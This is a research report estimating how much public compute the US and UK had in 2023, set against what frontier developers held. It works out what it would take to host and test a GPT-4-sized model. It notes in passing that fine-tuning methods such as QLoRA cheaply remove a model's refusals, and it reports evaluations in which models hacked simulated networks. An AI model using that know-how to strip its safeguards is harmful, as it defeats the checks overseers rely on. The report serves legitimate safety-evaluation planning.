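# Public computing in the US and UK compared with frontier AI developers' clusters in 2023

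## The question and the background it needs

Public compute means computers that a government owns or funds and opens to its own staff or to researchers it approves. Scientists who simulate weather, materials and stars have long been its main users. A possible new use arose in spring 2023, when ministers and officials in the United States and the United Kingdom wanted someone other than the developers to assess how dangerous the most capable AI models, including GPT-4, were. The companies that built these models are known in AI policy as frontier developers, and the best known in 2023 were OpenAI (the maker of GPT-4), Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They trained and ran their models on their own machines or on ones rented from cloud companies. It was unclear whether either government had a computer that could run such a model.

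In the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), an official said that major AI companies had agreed to an "independent, public evaluation" of their systems at DEF CON, a large hacker convention. The British Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access to models" for research and safety purposes. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the British government's team for studying the risks, wrote in its first progress report that a neutral third party had to develop the tests because "otherwise we risk AI companies marking their own homework". When the Taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, his department of roughly 1,500 civil servants employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years of experience.

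Sunak did not specify where the models would run, which affects how much control testers have. With API access, a tester sends prompts over the internet to a model on the developer's or a cloud company's machines and gets text back. The developer chooses the version, can see the prompts and can change the model from one day to the next. Hosting a test means running the model on the tester's own machine. The tester can keep the questions secret (useful if they concern pathogens or classified material), read the numbers inside the model while it runs, and modify it.

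In the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023), Hogarth wrote that model access "is only one part of the picture" and that a state also needs computers, for example for large-scale interpretability experiments, which try to trace how a model's internal numbers produce its answers. He did not claim that the Taskforce would run GPT-4 on a public machine, and much interpretability research uses smaller models that anyone can download. So a government's wish for more computing in 2023 is weak evidence that it planned to host a frontier model.

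### Models and the machines that run them

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights, has the model predict the next fragment of some text, measures how wrong the prediction was, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Training repeats these steps over an enormous collection of text for weeks or months.

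Inference takes place after training, with the weights fixed. The computer converts a user's prompt to numbers and multiplies them through the weights to produce one fragment of the reply. It then adds that fragment to the prompt and repeats the process. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can do this without the developer's help or knowledge. Most tests of a finished model consist of inference. Some add a little further training, called fine-tuning, for instance to find out how easily someone could remove the model's refusals.

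An ordinary processor, or CPU, handles many kinds of instruction. Training and inference consist mostly of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, and a chip that specialises in this can do far more of it per second. Such chips are called accelerators, and they include GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, which began as graphics processors, and Google's TPUs. The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), written by five experts under Zoubin Ghahramani of Cambridge University and Google, describes accelerators as "orders of magnitude" faster and more energy-efficient than CPUs for AI work.

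A node is one server, usually with four or eight accelerators in it. A cluster is many nodes on a network fast enough for all of them to work on one job, and without that network it would be a warehouse of chips. If a model's weights overflow the memory of one accelerator, engineers spread them over several, which then have to exchange intermediate results for every fragment of text. On a slow link they spend most of their time waiting. Researchers from Imperial College London and DeepMind met this problem with a neural network for quantum chemistry, which they introduced in 2020. As the UK government's panel told the story, commercial cloud was too expensive for the project and lacked suitable connections between accelerators, and the work went ahead on a German public machine with a grant of 850,000 GPU-hours. (A GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. A grant of this sort is an allocation,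 the usual way to get onto a shared public machine.)

A FLOP is a single operation, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of FLOP a machine performs each second. A job of 10^21 FLOP on a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s takes a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days. Real jobs run below a machine's theoretical speed because the chips have to wait for data. The share of that speed a job reaches is called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the same job takes 29 days. Official documents do not always use these terms consistently. The British panel's glossary defines "flops" as operations per second, then defines an exascale machine as one capable of an "Exaflop per second", which would literally mean operations per second per second. The intended meaning is 10^18 operations per second.

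The panel's most striking comparison is between a speed and an amount. It reported that since 2010 the speed of the world's fastest computer had grown 626-fold, while the amount of computing that the largest machine-learning models required had grown by a factor of ten billion. Ten billion is about 33 doublings, so over twelve years the requirement doubled about every four months. Elsewhere the panel quoted doubling times of three to six months. In 2010 a researcher could train a leading model on a desktop computer. For years the growth didn't worry anyone planning public supercomputers, because the models needed so little computing compared with what those machines could provide.

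### Why AI uses 16 bits and simulation uses 64

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and it has to round more coarsely when there are fewer of them. The standard 64-bit format keeps about sixteen significant decimal digits, while the two common 16-bit formats keep about three or slightly fewer. In one of these 16-bit formats, 2,048 plus 1 comes out as 2,048 because the next number the format can express is 2,050.

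Weather models need high numerical precision because errors carry forward. The program calculates the atmosphere a few minutes ahead, then uses the result as the starting point for the next few minutes. It repeats this over many steps, so an early error affects everything after it. Some forecasters have moved parts of their models to 32-bit numbers, but 64-bit numbers remain the norm for scientific simulation.

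Low precision harms neural networks far less. Each value inside the network is a sum of thousands of products, whose rounding errors fall in both directions and largely cancel. Training also compensates for some of the remaining error, because it adjusts the weights according to the mistakes the network makes with rounding included. Engineers still keep a few sensitive running totals in 32 bits. Using fewer digits greatly increases capacity. A billion weights fill 2 gigabytes instead of 8, the same wires carry four times as many numbers each second, and chip designers can fit many more multipliers into the same area of silicon.

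Published speeds are therefore hard to compare. The Top500 list, the standard ranking of supercomputers, uses a test at 64-bit precision, whereas companies that sell AI hardware usually quote speeds at 16-bit precision or lower. The UK government's panel reported both figures for the Italian supercomputer Leonardo, and its "AI performance" is more than fifty times its Top500 result. Much of that gap comes from the difference in precision, but the Top500 figure is also a measured result, while the other is a theoretical maximum.

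### Owned, funded and rented machines

"Government compute" can mean three different arrangements, and an official who wanted to run a model would have had to persuade different people under each.

Some agencies own computers and run them for their own work. In Britain these include the Met Office, the national weather service, and AWE, which builds and maintains the country's nuclear warheads. According to the UK government's panel, these systems offer "limited or no access to other users". Each agency decides what runs, and any new job takes time away from forecasts or weapons work.

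Governments also fund computers for academics. UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder, pays for national and regional systems in Britain, and the National Science Foundation does much the same in the United States. Researchers apply, and reviewers judge whether the project is technically feasible and scientifically worthwhile. The British panel observed that this arrangement "prioritises excellent science rather than mission-led activity". A safety test that a minister wants by a certain date is mission-led, so it would not be a priority under this arrangement.

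Companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google own commercial clouds and rent out machines by the hour. Strictly speaking, this isn't public compute, but a government with a budget and a contract can use it, often quickly. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, was already buying cloud credits for researchers, some of whom found the cost prohibitive. OpenAI used Microsoft's Azure cloud for GPT-4, so a government that rented machines there to check the model would have used the same cloud provider as the company it was checking.

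Many machines don't fit neatly into these categories. The US Department of Energy owns the supercomputer Frontier, but outside scientists, including British ones, can compete for time on it. The Met Office has a partnership with Microsoft that combines Azure with a conventional supercomputer. Nvidia gave universities and the National Health Service free time on Cambridge-1, a machine it owned in the UK. The panel thought this kind of access was too "ad hoc" and "preferential" for important public research to depend on.

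A country also doesn't necessarily control the machines it hosts. In 2026, the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* estimated that the UK hosted around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but had sovereign control over only about 0.1%.

### From ChatGPT to the AI Safety Institute

The main events fall within twelve months:

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT. A year later the ministerial foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes this as "a Sputnik moment for humanity".
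- 24 January 2023: The White House announces the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), a plan for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) that researchers across the country would share.
- March 2023: Ghahramani's panel publishes its review on the 6th and recommends, among other things, a British AI Research Resource. OpenAI releases GPT-4. The British government announces a taskforce on foundation models, the broad class of general-purpose systems that includes GPT-4.
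- 24 April 2023: The taskforce gets its first money, in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*.
- 4 May 2023: Vice President Kamala Harris meets the heads of four AI companies. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) names seven developers that have committed to the DEF CON evaluation.
- 18 June 2023: Hogarth becomes chair of the taskforce.
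- 7 September 2023: The taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- 26 October 2023: Sunak announces that an AI Safety Institute will succeed it. Michelle Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, the technology secretary's letter to a House of Lords committee, confirms the change on 2 November.

The taskforce's purpose changed considerably between April and September. In April the UK government wanted "sovereign" national capabilities and wide adoption of AI in public services, with safety as a condition of both. That programme might have required a machine for training a British model. In June, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research as a key focus. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the September change of name acknowledged the team's role in evaluating risk at the frontier. Testing another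 developer's finished model requires a different amount of computing from training a new one.

Both national plans came before this shift and focused mainly on researchers who lacked computing power, although the NAIRR Task Force listed testing, evaluation and AI safety among the fields that would benefit.

In August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had already urged the British review to help researchers outside the AI companies examine models trained with large amounts of computing. In a later response, GovAI (2023) explained that systems on this scale tend to have capabilities that are "difficult to predict in advance". If that's right, someone has to run a model to find out what it will do, because a government can't learn this from a description of how the developer built it.

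Judging whether a public machine could have been used to test a frontier model starts with how much memory the model's weights take up and how much arithmetic its answers require. The report then compares the American and British public systems with those requirements and with the developers' own clusters. The machines' owners published speeds at different precisions, so the figures need converting to one scale. Even on a large enough machine, a tester has to get time and make the software work, and the developer has to agree to store its weights there. The expansion plans of 2023 come last because their value depends on which of these obstacles more hardware would have removed.

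## How much compute a test needs

The word "test" covers anything from typing questions into a laptop to months of work on thousands of chips. A government that wanted to examine a frontier model in 2023 could have tried five kinds, listed here roughly from the least hardware to the most:

- Prompting through an API: the tester needs only an ordinary computer.
- Hosted inference: the tester's own machine has to hold all the weights.
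- Fine-tuning: the tester trains the finished model a little further, for instance to remove its refusals.
- Studying the internals: the tester records or alters the numbers inside the model while it runs.
- Training a comparable model: the tester repeats the developer's work from random weights, for instance to find out when during training a dangerous ability appears.

Work on a model's internals is hard to place in this order, because the simplest experiments need barely more compute than inference. For all five, the memory required determines how many accelerators the tester needs, and the amount of arithmetic determines how long the job runs.

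### Fitting the weights into memory

Engineers also call a model's weights its parameters, and the memory they take up is a simple product:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

At 16-bit precision, each parameter takes 2 bytes. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and so takes up 350 GB. *LoRA* (2021) lists the same file size. When OpenAI built GPT-4, the usual accelerator for AI work was Nvidia's A100, which came with 40 or 80 GB of memory. Five 80 GB A100s can hold GPT-3, but in practice a tester would use one node of eight.

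*LLM.int8()* (2022) lists the hardware that could run two freely downloadable models of GPT-3's size. At 16 bits per parameter, the models fit on eight 80-GB A100s but not on eight 40-GB ones, which together are 30 GB short. At 8 bits, they fit on eight RTX 3090s, which are gaming cards. So by 2022 a university department could host a model as large as GPT-3 without a supercomputer.

GPT-4 is much larger, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds its size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. The figures in general use come from a leak. In July 2023, Patel and Wong published details they had collected from many sources in an article titled *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. Most of it was for subscribers, and the open introduction gave the size only as "larger than 1 trillion parameters". A Twitter summary of the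 rest, which Thompson (2023) preserved after its author deleted it, puts GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers.

At 16 bits each, 1.8 trillion parameters take up 3.6 TB. That fills the memory of 45 A100s with 80 GB each, leaving no room to process any input.

According to the leak, GPT-4 is a "mixture of experts". Most of the model's parameters are in 16 blocks, called experts, of about 111 billion parameters each, and a small routing program sends each fragment of text through two of them. Another 55 billion parameters process every fragment. The model therefore uses only about 280 billion parameters for each fragment, but all 1.8 trillion must stay in memory because the next fragment may go to any of the experts. Much confusion about GPT-4's requirements comes from mixing up the total number of parameters, which determines how much memory it needs, with the number active,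 which determines how much arithmetic it does.

OpenAI never confirmed any of this. The leaked figures are at least consistent, since sixteen experts and the common part make 1.83 trillion parameters, and two experts and the common part make 277 billion. The outside support is weak. In June 2023 the programmer George Hotz described GPT-4 as eight models of 220 billion parameters, 1.76 trillion in all; The Decoder (2023) noted that OpenAI made no statement. Hotz's total agrees with the later leak but his design doesn't, so the accounts may have been independent, or both may repeat the same rumour about the total. In March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive showed a slide with a 1.8-trillion-parameter "GPT-MoE", and Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) reported that many people took it to be GPT-4. However, Thompson quotes the news site Semafor, which had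 spoken to eight people with inside knowledge and put the figure at 1 trillion. If Semafor was right, the weights fill 25 A100s instead of 45. Either way, the model is far too big for one node but fits easily on an ordinary academic cluster.

### Long prompts and many users

To produce each new fragment, a language model looks back over everything in the prompt and in its own reply so far. Recalculating all that at every step would be wasteful, so the software stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier fragment in every layer. Engineers call this store the KV cache. (They also call the fragments tokens. A token is a short word or part of a longer one.) The cache grows with each token of each conversation:

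cache = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The "heads" are parallel copies of the looking-back mechanism. In *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) calculated the size of the cache for a model of 13 billion parameters. Each token needs 800 KB, so a conversation of 2,048 tokens, the longest that model can handle, needs 1.6 GB. On a 40-GB A100, the weights take 26 GB and the cache gets about 12 GB, enough for seven such conversations at once. Software of the time wasted much of the cache by reserving space for the longest possible reply to every prompt. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20% to 38% of the cache memory held anything useful. Their program, vLLM, handled two to four times as many requests on the same hardware.

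In large models, the cache can take more memory than the weights. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022), a Google paper on running models of over 500 billion parameters, calculates that the cache for 512 conversations of 2,048 tokens each would need 3 TB, three times as much as the model itself. A single long prompt can also make the cache larger than the weights. For a prompt of 128,000 tokens on a model of 70 billion parameters, *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) gives a cache of 336 GB, against 140 GB for the weights. Designers can shrink the cache by letting several heads use the same keys and values, which in that model reduces it from 336 GB to 42 GB.

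GPT-4 reportedly uses only one set of keys and values for all heads, the minimum possible. If each key and each value has 128 numbers, a common choice, an 8,000-token prompt needs about half a gigabyte. Splitting the model over eight chips can require each chip to keep its own copy, which would raise the total to 4 GB, still very little compared with 3.6 TB.

According to the leak, OpenAI served GPT-4 from several clusters of 128 GPUs in different data centres. If these were 80-GB chips, each cluster had 10.2 TB of memory, nearly three times what the weights need. OpenAI had to answer many users quickly and at the same time, whereas a tester with a fixed list of questions can queue them.

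A tester could use fewer than 128 chips, but 56 is a more realistic minimum than 45. Nvidia's published benchmarks for its own inference software, which Pope and colleagues compared with their results, include a 530-billion-parameter model running on as few as 16 A100s, with the weights filling 83% of the memory. Filling the same share with GPT-4 would take 55 A100s, which rounds up to 56, or seven nodes of eight. These would have 880 GB left over, enough for well over a hundred prompts of 8,000 tokens at once. Nvidia's newer H100 would hardly reduce the minimum, because it does more than twice the arithmetic of the A100 but also has 80 GB of memory.

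These chips also have to be in a cluster. According to the leak, each node holds a run of consecutive layers and passes its result on once per token. Within a node, eight chips split every layer between them and constantly exchange results over very fast links. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) reports that when each layer of a 40-billion-parameter model was split across two nodes instead, the chips ran at less than 5% of their theoretical speed.

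### Arithmetic and time

Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Attention, the step in which the model looks back at earlier tokens, adds a little more, but Pope and colleagues say it can often be left out of the estimate. At 280 billion active parameters, GPT-4 would need 560 billion FLOP per token. The leaked text gives "560 TFLOPs", which is a thousand times too high and would raise the estimated time for a test from hours to months.

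Suppose a tester wants to run 20 million tokens. MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam for language models, has about 14,000 questions, so that allows about 1,400 tokens for each question and answer. Running all the tokens would take 1.12 × 10^19 FLOP. An A100's theoretical speed at 16 bits is 312 trillion FLOP/s, so 128 of them running at that speed would finish in under five minutes.

The chips would run far below their peak speed. To produce one token for one user, a chip has to read its share of the model's weights from memory, but it does only two operations with each weight. On the 56-chip machine, each A100 holds about 64 GB of weights and takes roughly 32 milliseconds to read them. In that time it could do the arithmetic for about a thousand tokens. If each node processes only ten to fifty prompts at once, utilisation is between 1% and 5%. Processing more prompts together would raise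 utilisation, because they share each read of the weights, but the memory needed for the cache limits how many fit.

Pope and colleagues did better on 64 of Google's TPUs with a model of 540 billion parameters. They reached 76% of the chips' peak throughput when the model processed long texts in large batches, 33% when it generated text in large batches, and 14% when it generated text quickly for a few users. But their model was dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token, and Google's engineers had tuned the software for it. A mixture of experts sends the prompts in a batch to different experts, so fewer prompts share each reading of the weights from memory. A government team new to the model should plan for the low end.

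At 5% utilisation, the 20 million tokens take about an hour and a half on 128 A100s, and at 1% they take nearly eight hours. On 56 A100s, they take roughly 4 to 18 hours over the same range of utilisation. In either case, the job uses between 200 and 1,000 GPU-hours.

Tests that people have run suggest this estimate is the right order of magnitude, though a little low. HELM, a broad set of language-model tests that Stanford University released in 2022, took up to 4,200 GPU-hours for dense models of GPT-3's size, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That would take 33 hours on 128 chips. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) reports generating 2.96 billion tokens from 20 much smaller models in 7,445 GPU-hours, or about 400,000 tokens per GPU-hour. The estimate for GPT-4 is 20,000 to 100,000 tokens per GPU-hour.

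The same 20 million tokens would have cost at most about $1,200 through the API, at the $0.06 per thousand tokens that Patel and Wong quoted, so saving money would not have been a reason to host GPT-4 for this amount of use.

### What 8-bit weights change

Storing weights at 8 bits halves GPT-4's reported size to 1.8 TB. The weights alone then fit on 23 A100s, and the tester needs 28, or four nodes, to keep the same headroom as before. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, because the usual method converts each weight back to 16 bits before multiplying. The speedup comes from reading half as many bytes. Pope and colleagues found that chip time per token fell by about half when the model was answering a few users quickly, and hardly at all in large batches.

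They saw no noticeable loss of quality at 8 bits. A safety tester has more reason to worry about small differences than a company serving chat, since the compressed model is not quite the one the public uses. Running a few hundred of the less sensitive questions through the API as well would be a cheap way to check for differences. The public version may also have been compressed. Thompson quotes OpenAI's leaders as saying in June 2023 that "we do a lot of quantization", which means storing weights in fewer bits.

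### Fine-tuning

Training needs far more memory than inference because it must also store the data used to update each weight. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that Adam, the most common training method, needs 16 bytes per parameter, eight times as much as inference. The weight and its gradient, the direction in which the weight should move, take 2 bytes each. A more exact 32-bit copy of the weight, a running average of past gradients and a running measure of how much they vary take 4 bytes each. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this calculation. Discarding each gradient as soon as it has been used can reduce the total to about 14 bytes.

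For 1.8 trillion parameters this means 25 to 29 TB, or 315 to 360 A100s. Even that assumes the software splits the material across chips without duplicating any of it, a technique Rajbhandari and colleagues introduced. Their sum also leaves out intermediate results, which took about another 60 GB for a 100-billion-parameter model. Some published totals are lower. *LoRA* puts ordinary training of GPT-3 at 1.2 TB, about 7 bytes per parameter, and at that rate GPT-4 would need around 155 A100s. A tester would be safer planning for 14 to 16 bytes per parameter.

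Once the model fits on the hardware, training is quick. It takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, because working backwards from the error takes roughly twice as much compute as producing the answer. Even at 5% utilisation, 360 A100s could train on 20 million tokens of new text in less than two hours.

Lighter fine-tuning methods, such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), need much less memory. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small grids of new numbers added beside them, so only the new numbers need gradients and running averages. For GPT-3, this cut memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, the size of the weights themselves, and the trained part took up 35 MB. A tester who could host GPT-4 on 56 A100s could therefore also fine-tune it there, in one to seven hours for the same 20 million tokens.

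Compression also reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning, but only when the original weights are frozen. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier compression methods worked for inference but failed in training, so full fine-tuning would still have needed 315 to 360 chips. QLoRA's own method keeps the frozen weights at 4 bits and the added numbers at 16. It cut the memory for fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, which fits on one graphics card. In proportion, GPT-4 would need 17 A100s, but this is a long extrapolation because the largest model tested had 65 billion parameters. Using 8 bits, a more cautious choice, would take 28 A100s.

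This matters for safety testing because removing a model's refusals doesn't require retraining the whole model. QLoRA, published in May 2023, gave testers a way to do it with no more hardware than inference needed.

### Studying the internals

Interpretability experiments differ too much for an equally simple formula. Reading a model's intermediate numbers as it runs takes almost no extra compute. Saving them takes a lot of disk space but no more accelerators. GPT-3, whose design is public, has 96 layers that each pass on 12,288 numbers per token. Saving all of these at 16 bits takes 2.4 MB per token, so 20 million tokens would fill 47 TB, more than a hundred times the size of the model.

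Some experiments also trace an answer backwards to find which internal numbers contributed to it. This is like training without updating the weights, so it doesn't need Adam's running averages, but the intermediate results have to stay in memory until the backward pass reaches them. Rajbhandari and colleagues measured 60 GB of such results when a model with 3 GB of weights processed 32 texts of about a thousand tokens at once. Recalculating some of the results when needed reduced this to 8 GB but required a third more arithmetic. Processing fewer texts at a time also saves memory, though it takes longer. So 56 A100s could be enough here as well, with much less memory to spare.

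This work takes a lot of compute because it repeats the same test many times. A researcher might switch off each of GPT-4's 120 layers in turn to see which ones a dangerous answer depends on, running the full 20 million tokens each time. The text already exists, so the model can read it in large batches, and 30% utilisation is a fair assumption. The experiment would take 56 A100s about three days. A finer one that switched off single components within the layers would take months, so the researcher would have to use fewer questions.

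### Training a comparable model

According to the leak, training GPT-4 took 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token for 280 billion parameters and the reported 13 trillion tokens of text. The 20-million-token test needs about one two-millionth of that. At the reported utilisation of around a third, training takes 56 million GPU-hours. That would keep the 128 GPUs of a serving cluster busy for 50 years, whereas OpenAI reportedly used about 25,000 A100s for some three months. Reducing the storage needed for the weights would not appreciably change the training time.

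The compute required has kept rising. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, over twenty times its estimate for GPT-4.

### Agent tests in 2025 and 2026

Twenty million tokens was a generous allowance for a 2023-style question-and-answer test. Many later tests have the model act as an agent, using tools such as a web browser or a command line to work through a task by itself in dozens or hundreds of steps. The model rereads its own history at each step, which adds to the token count. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models through nine agent benchmarks. The 21,730 attempts used 2.5 billion tokens, about 115,000 each, and cost around $40,000 in total.

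Harder tasks need far more compute. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), reports the effect of raising the token limit in the institute's tests. Earlier tests of hacking skills allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, but about 8% of the tasks could be solved only with 10 million or more. Under the old limit, one recent model could reliably do tasks that take a person 40 minutes, and with 50 million tokens it could do tasks that take around four hours. On "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens, which is more than the whole budget of the 2023-style test.

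The AI Security Institute has since allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on that network and made ten attempts per model, so one model could use up to a billion tokens on one exercise. A model of GPT-4's reported size would need 56 A100s for one to five weeks to process a billion tokens. It would need more chips only if the agent's long history overflowed the spare memory. Adding machines can't shorten a single attempt below a certain time, because each step depends on the one before. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* reports that one attempt with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 100 million tokens took about ten hours and cost roughly $80.

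Prices have fallen fast enough to hide much of this growth. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. In the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's newest models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated company network with a reviewed security design, no planted way in and no security team watching. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful attack took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Repeating runs to check a model's consistency raises the cost again. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts eight repetitions of the $40,000 leaderboard at $320,000.

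### Requirements by type of test

The figures below are for a model of GPT-4's reported size on 80-GB A100s. Hours are based on using the minimum number of chips needed to run each test at 16-bit precision, with utilisation of 1% to 5% for generating text, 5% to 30% for fine-tuning, 30% for the internals experiment and about a third for full training.

| Test | Minimum A100s, 16-bit weights | Minimum A100s, 8-bit weights | Hours | GPU-hours |
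|---|---|---|---|---|
| API prompting, 20 million tokens | 0 | 0 | Depends on the developer's limits | 0 for the tester |
| Hosted inference, 20 million tokens | 56 (45 for the weights alone) | 28 (23 for the weights alone) | 4–18 | 200–1,000 |
| Hosted agent test, 1 billion tokens | 56 | 28 | 180–890 | 10,000–50,000 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, 20 million tokens | 56 | 28 | 1–7 | 70–400 |
| Full fine-tuning, 20 million tokens | 315–360 | No saving | Under 2 | 100–600 |
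| Internals: 120 repeats of 20 million tokens | 56 | 28 | About 70 | 4,000 |
| Training a comparable model | 315–360 to hold it | No saving | About 156,000 on 360 chips (18 years) | 56 million |

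## What frontier developers had

Frontier developers sized their clusters for training, which made them dozens or hundreds of times larger than the 56 A100s a tester would have needed. Their exact size is harder to determine because companies mostly published chip counts when promoting a machine.

In *GPU Clusters*, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) list over 500 machines found in papers, press releases, news articles and benchmark results. They rate how certain it is that each one exists roughly as described, and they estimate that the list covers only 10–20% of the world's GPU-cluster performance. In their list, the private sector's share of AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

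The table below uses a similar but simpler rating. "Disclosed" means the owner or its cloud partner published the number. "Measured" means the machine ran a public benchmark on that many chips, so the figure is a minimum. "Reported" means the number comes from anonymous sources.

| Developer and machine | Date | Chips | Total memory | Owner or operator | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first Azure supercomputer | May 2020 | 10,000 V100s | 160–320 TB | Microsoft | Disclosed |
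| OpenAI, GPT-4 training cluster | 2022 | 20,000–25,000 A100s | 800–2,000 TB | Microsoft | Reported |
| Azure, MLPerf run | November 2023 | 10,752 H100s | 860 TB | Microsoft | Measured |
| Azure, Eagle | November 2023 | 14,400 H100s | 1,150 TB | Microsoft | Measured |
| Google, one TPU v4 pod | From 2020 | 4,096 TPU v4s | 141 TB | Google | Disclosed and measured |
| Google, training of PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4s | 211 TB | Google | Disclosed |
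| Meta, Research SuperCluster | May 2023 | 16,000 A100s | 1,280 TB | Meta | Disclosed |
| Inflection AI, in operation | June 2023 | 3,584 H100s | 287 TB | CoreWeave | Measured |
| Inflection AI, planned | June 2023 | 22,000 H100s | 1,760 TB | CoreWeave | Disclosed as a plan |
| Anthropic | 2023 | No published count | Unknown | Google and Amazon | None |

The V100, Nvidia's predecessor to the A100, has 16 or 32 GB of memory. The figure for Meta assumes 80 GB per chip. The smallest machine here has enough memory to hold 39 copies of GPT-4's weights, which reportedly take up 3.6 TB.

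### OpenAI's machines at Microsoft

OpenAI trained its models on computers that Microsoft built and owned. In May 2020, Microsoft announced a supercomputer "built in collaboration with and exclusively for OpenAI". It had 10,000 GPUs, more than 285,000 CPU cores and a 400-gigabit-per-second network connection for each GPU server. The GPUs were V100s, although Microsoft did not name the chip in the announcement. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on this machine. Microsoft said the machine would rank among the world's five fastest supercomputers, but never submitted a result to the Top500 list.

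Microsoft has published much less about the machine that trained GPT-4. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said in 2024 that the company delivered it in 2022, and compared its size to an orca's and the 2020 machine's to a shark's. The closest thing to an official number is from March 2023, when a Microsoft manager spoke of learning to run "literally tens of thousands of co-located GPUs" on one InfiniBand network, a type of fast link common in supercomputers. She was describing the company's work on AI clusters in general and did not mention GPT-4.

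According to the leak described earlier, GPT-4 was trained on 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Patel and Wong's article, later put the number at about 20,000 A100s. It kept the same number of days and the same amount of arithmetic, which would imply utilisation of 40–44% instead of the leak's 32–36%. In another article, SemiAnalysis estimated that Microsoft's cluster in Iowa, where it says OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, holds about 25,000 A100s. Both numbers could be right if the cluster held 25,000 chips and the GPT-4 run used 20,000 of them, but SemiAnalysis doesn't say so.

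The power supply is one check on the figure of 25,000 chips. SemiAnalysis believes that OpenAI used two halls of one building in Iowa, with about 19 MW of power, or 760 watts per chip. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, and its share of the power for the server, network and cooling could plausibly account for the rest. This is only weak support, because SemiAnalysis may have worked out the number of chips from the power supply.

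All these figures come from one firm or a summary of its work, so their repetition elsewhere doesn't make them more reliable. Still, they are consistent with Microsoft's "tens of thousands", and an error of a few thousand chips wouldn't change whether a public machine could host the finished model.

Used hardware has since provided a little more evidence. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*, from October 2026, describes 300 racks with 9,600 A100s on sale for $59.7 million. The servers contain a network card that Microsoft designed for Azure, so they very probably came from a Microsoft data centre. Nobody has shown that they came from Iowa or that they trained GPT-4.

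The listing is for A100s with 40 GB of memory, but the seller's parent company has described a larger stock of both 40-GB and 80-GB chips. If OpenAI's machine also mixed the two, its memory could have been anywhere between the limits in the table. The 128-GPU clusters that reportedly served GPT-4 to users could have worked with either version. With 40-GB chips, such a cluster has 5.1 TB of memory, and GPT-4's weights fill 70% of it.

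### Azure's H100s in November 2023

By late 2023 Microsoft was installing H100s, and two public benchmarks gave far better evidence of how many than was available for the GPT-4 machine.

MLPerf is a set of speed tests run by MLCommons, an industry consortium. Its training tests measure how long each entrant takes to train the same model to the same standard. Microsoft Azure's *Azure sets a scale record in large language model training* reports a run that finished the GPT-3 test in four minutes on 10,752 H100s in 1,344 virtual machines (rented servers, here with eight GPUs each). Microsoft wrote that it trained the model "to completion", which is misleading because the test starts from a partly trained copy. Training GPT-3 from random weights would have taken the same chips around four hours even at their theoretical maximum speed.

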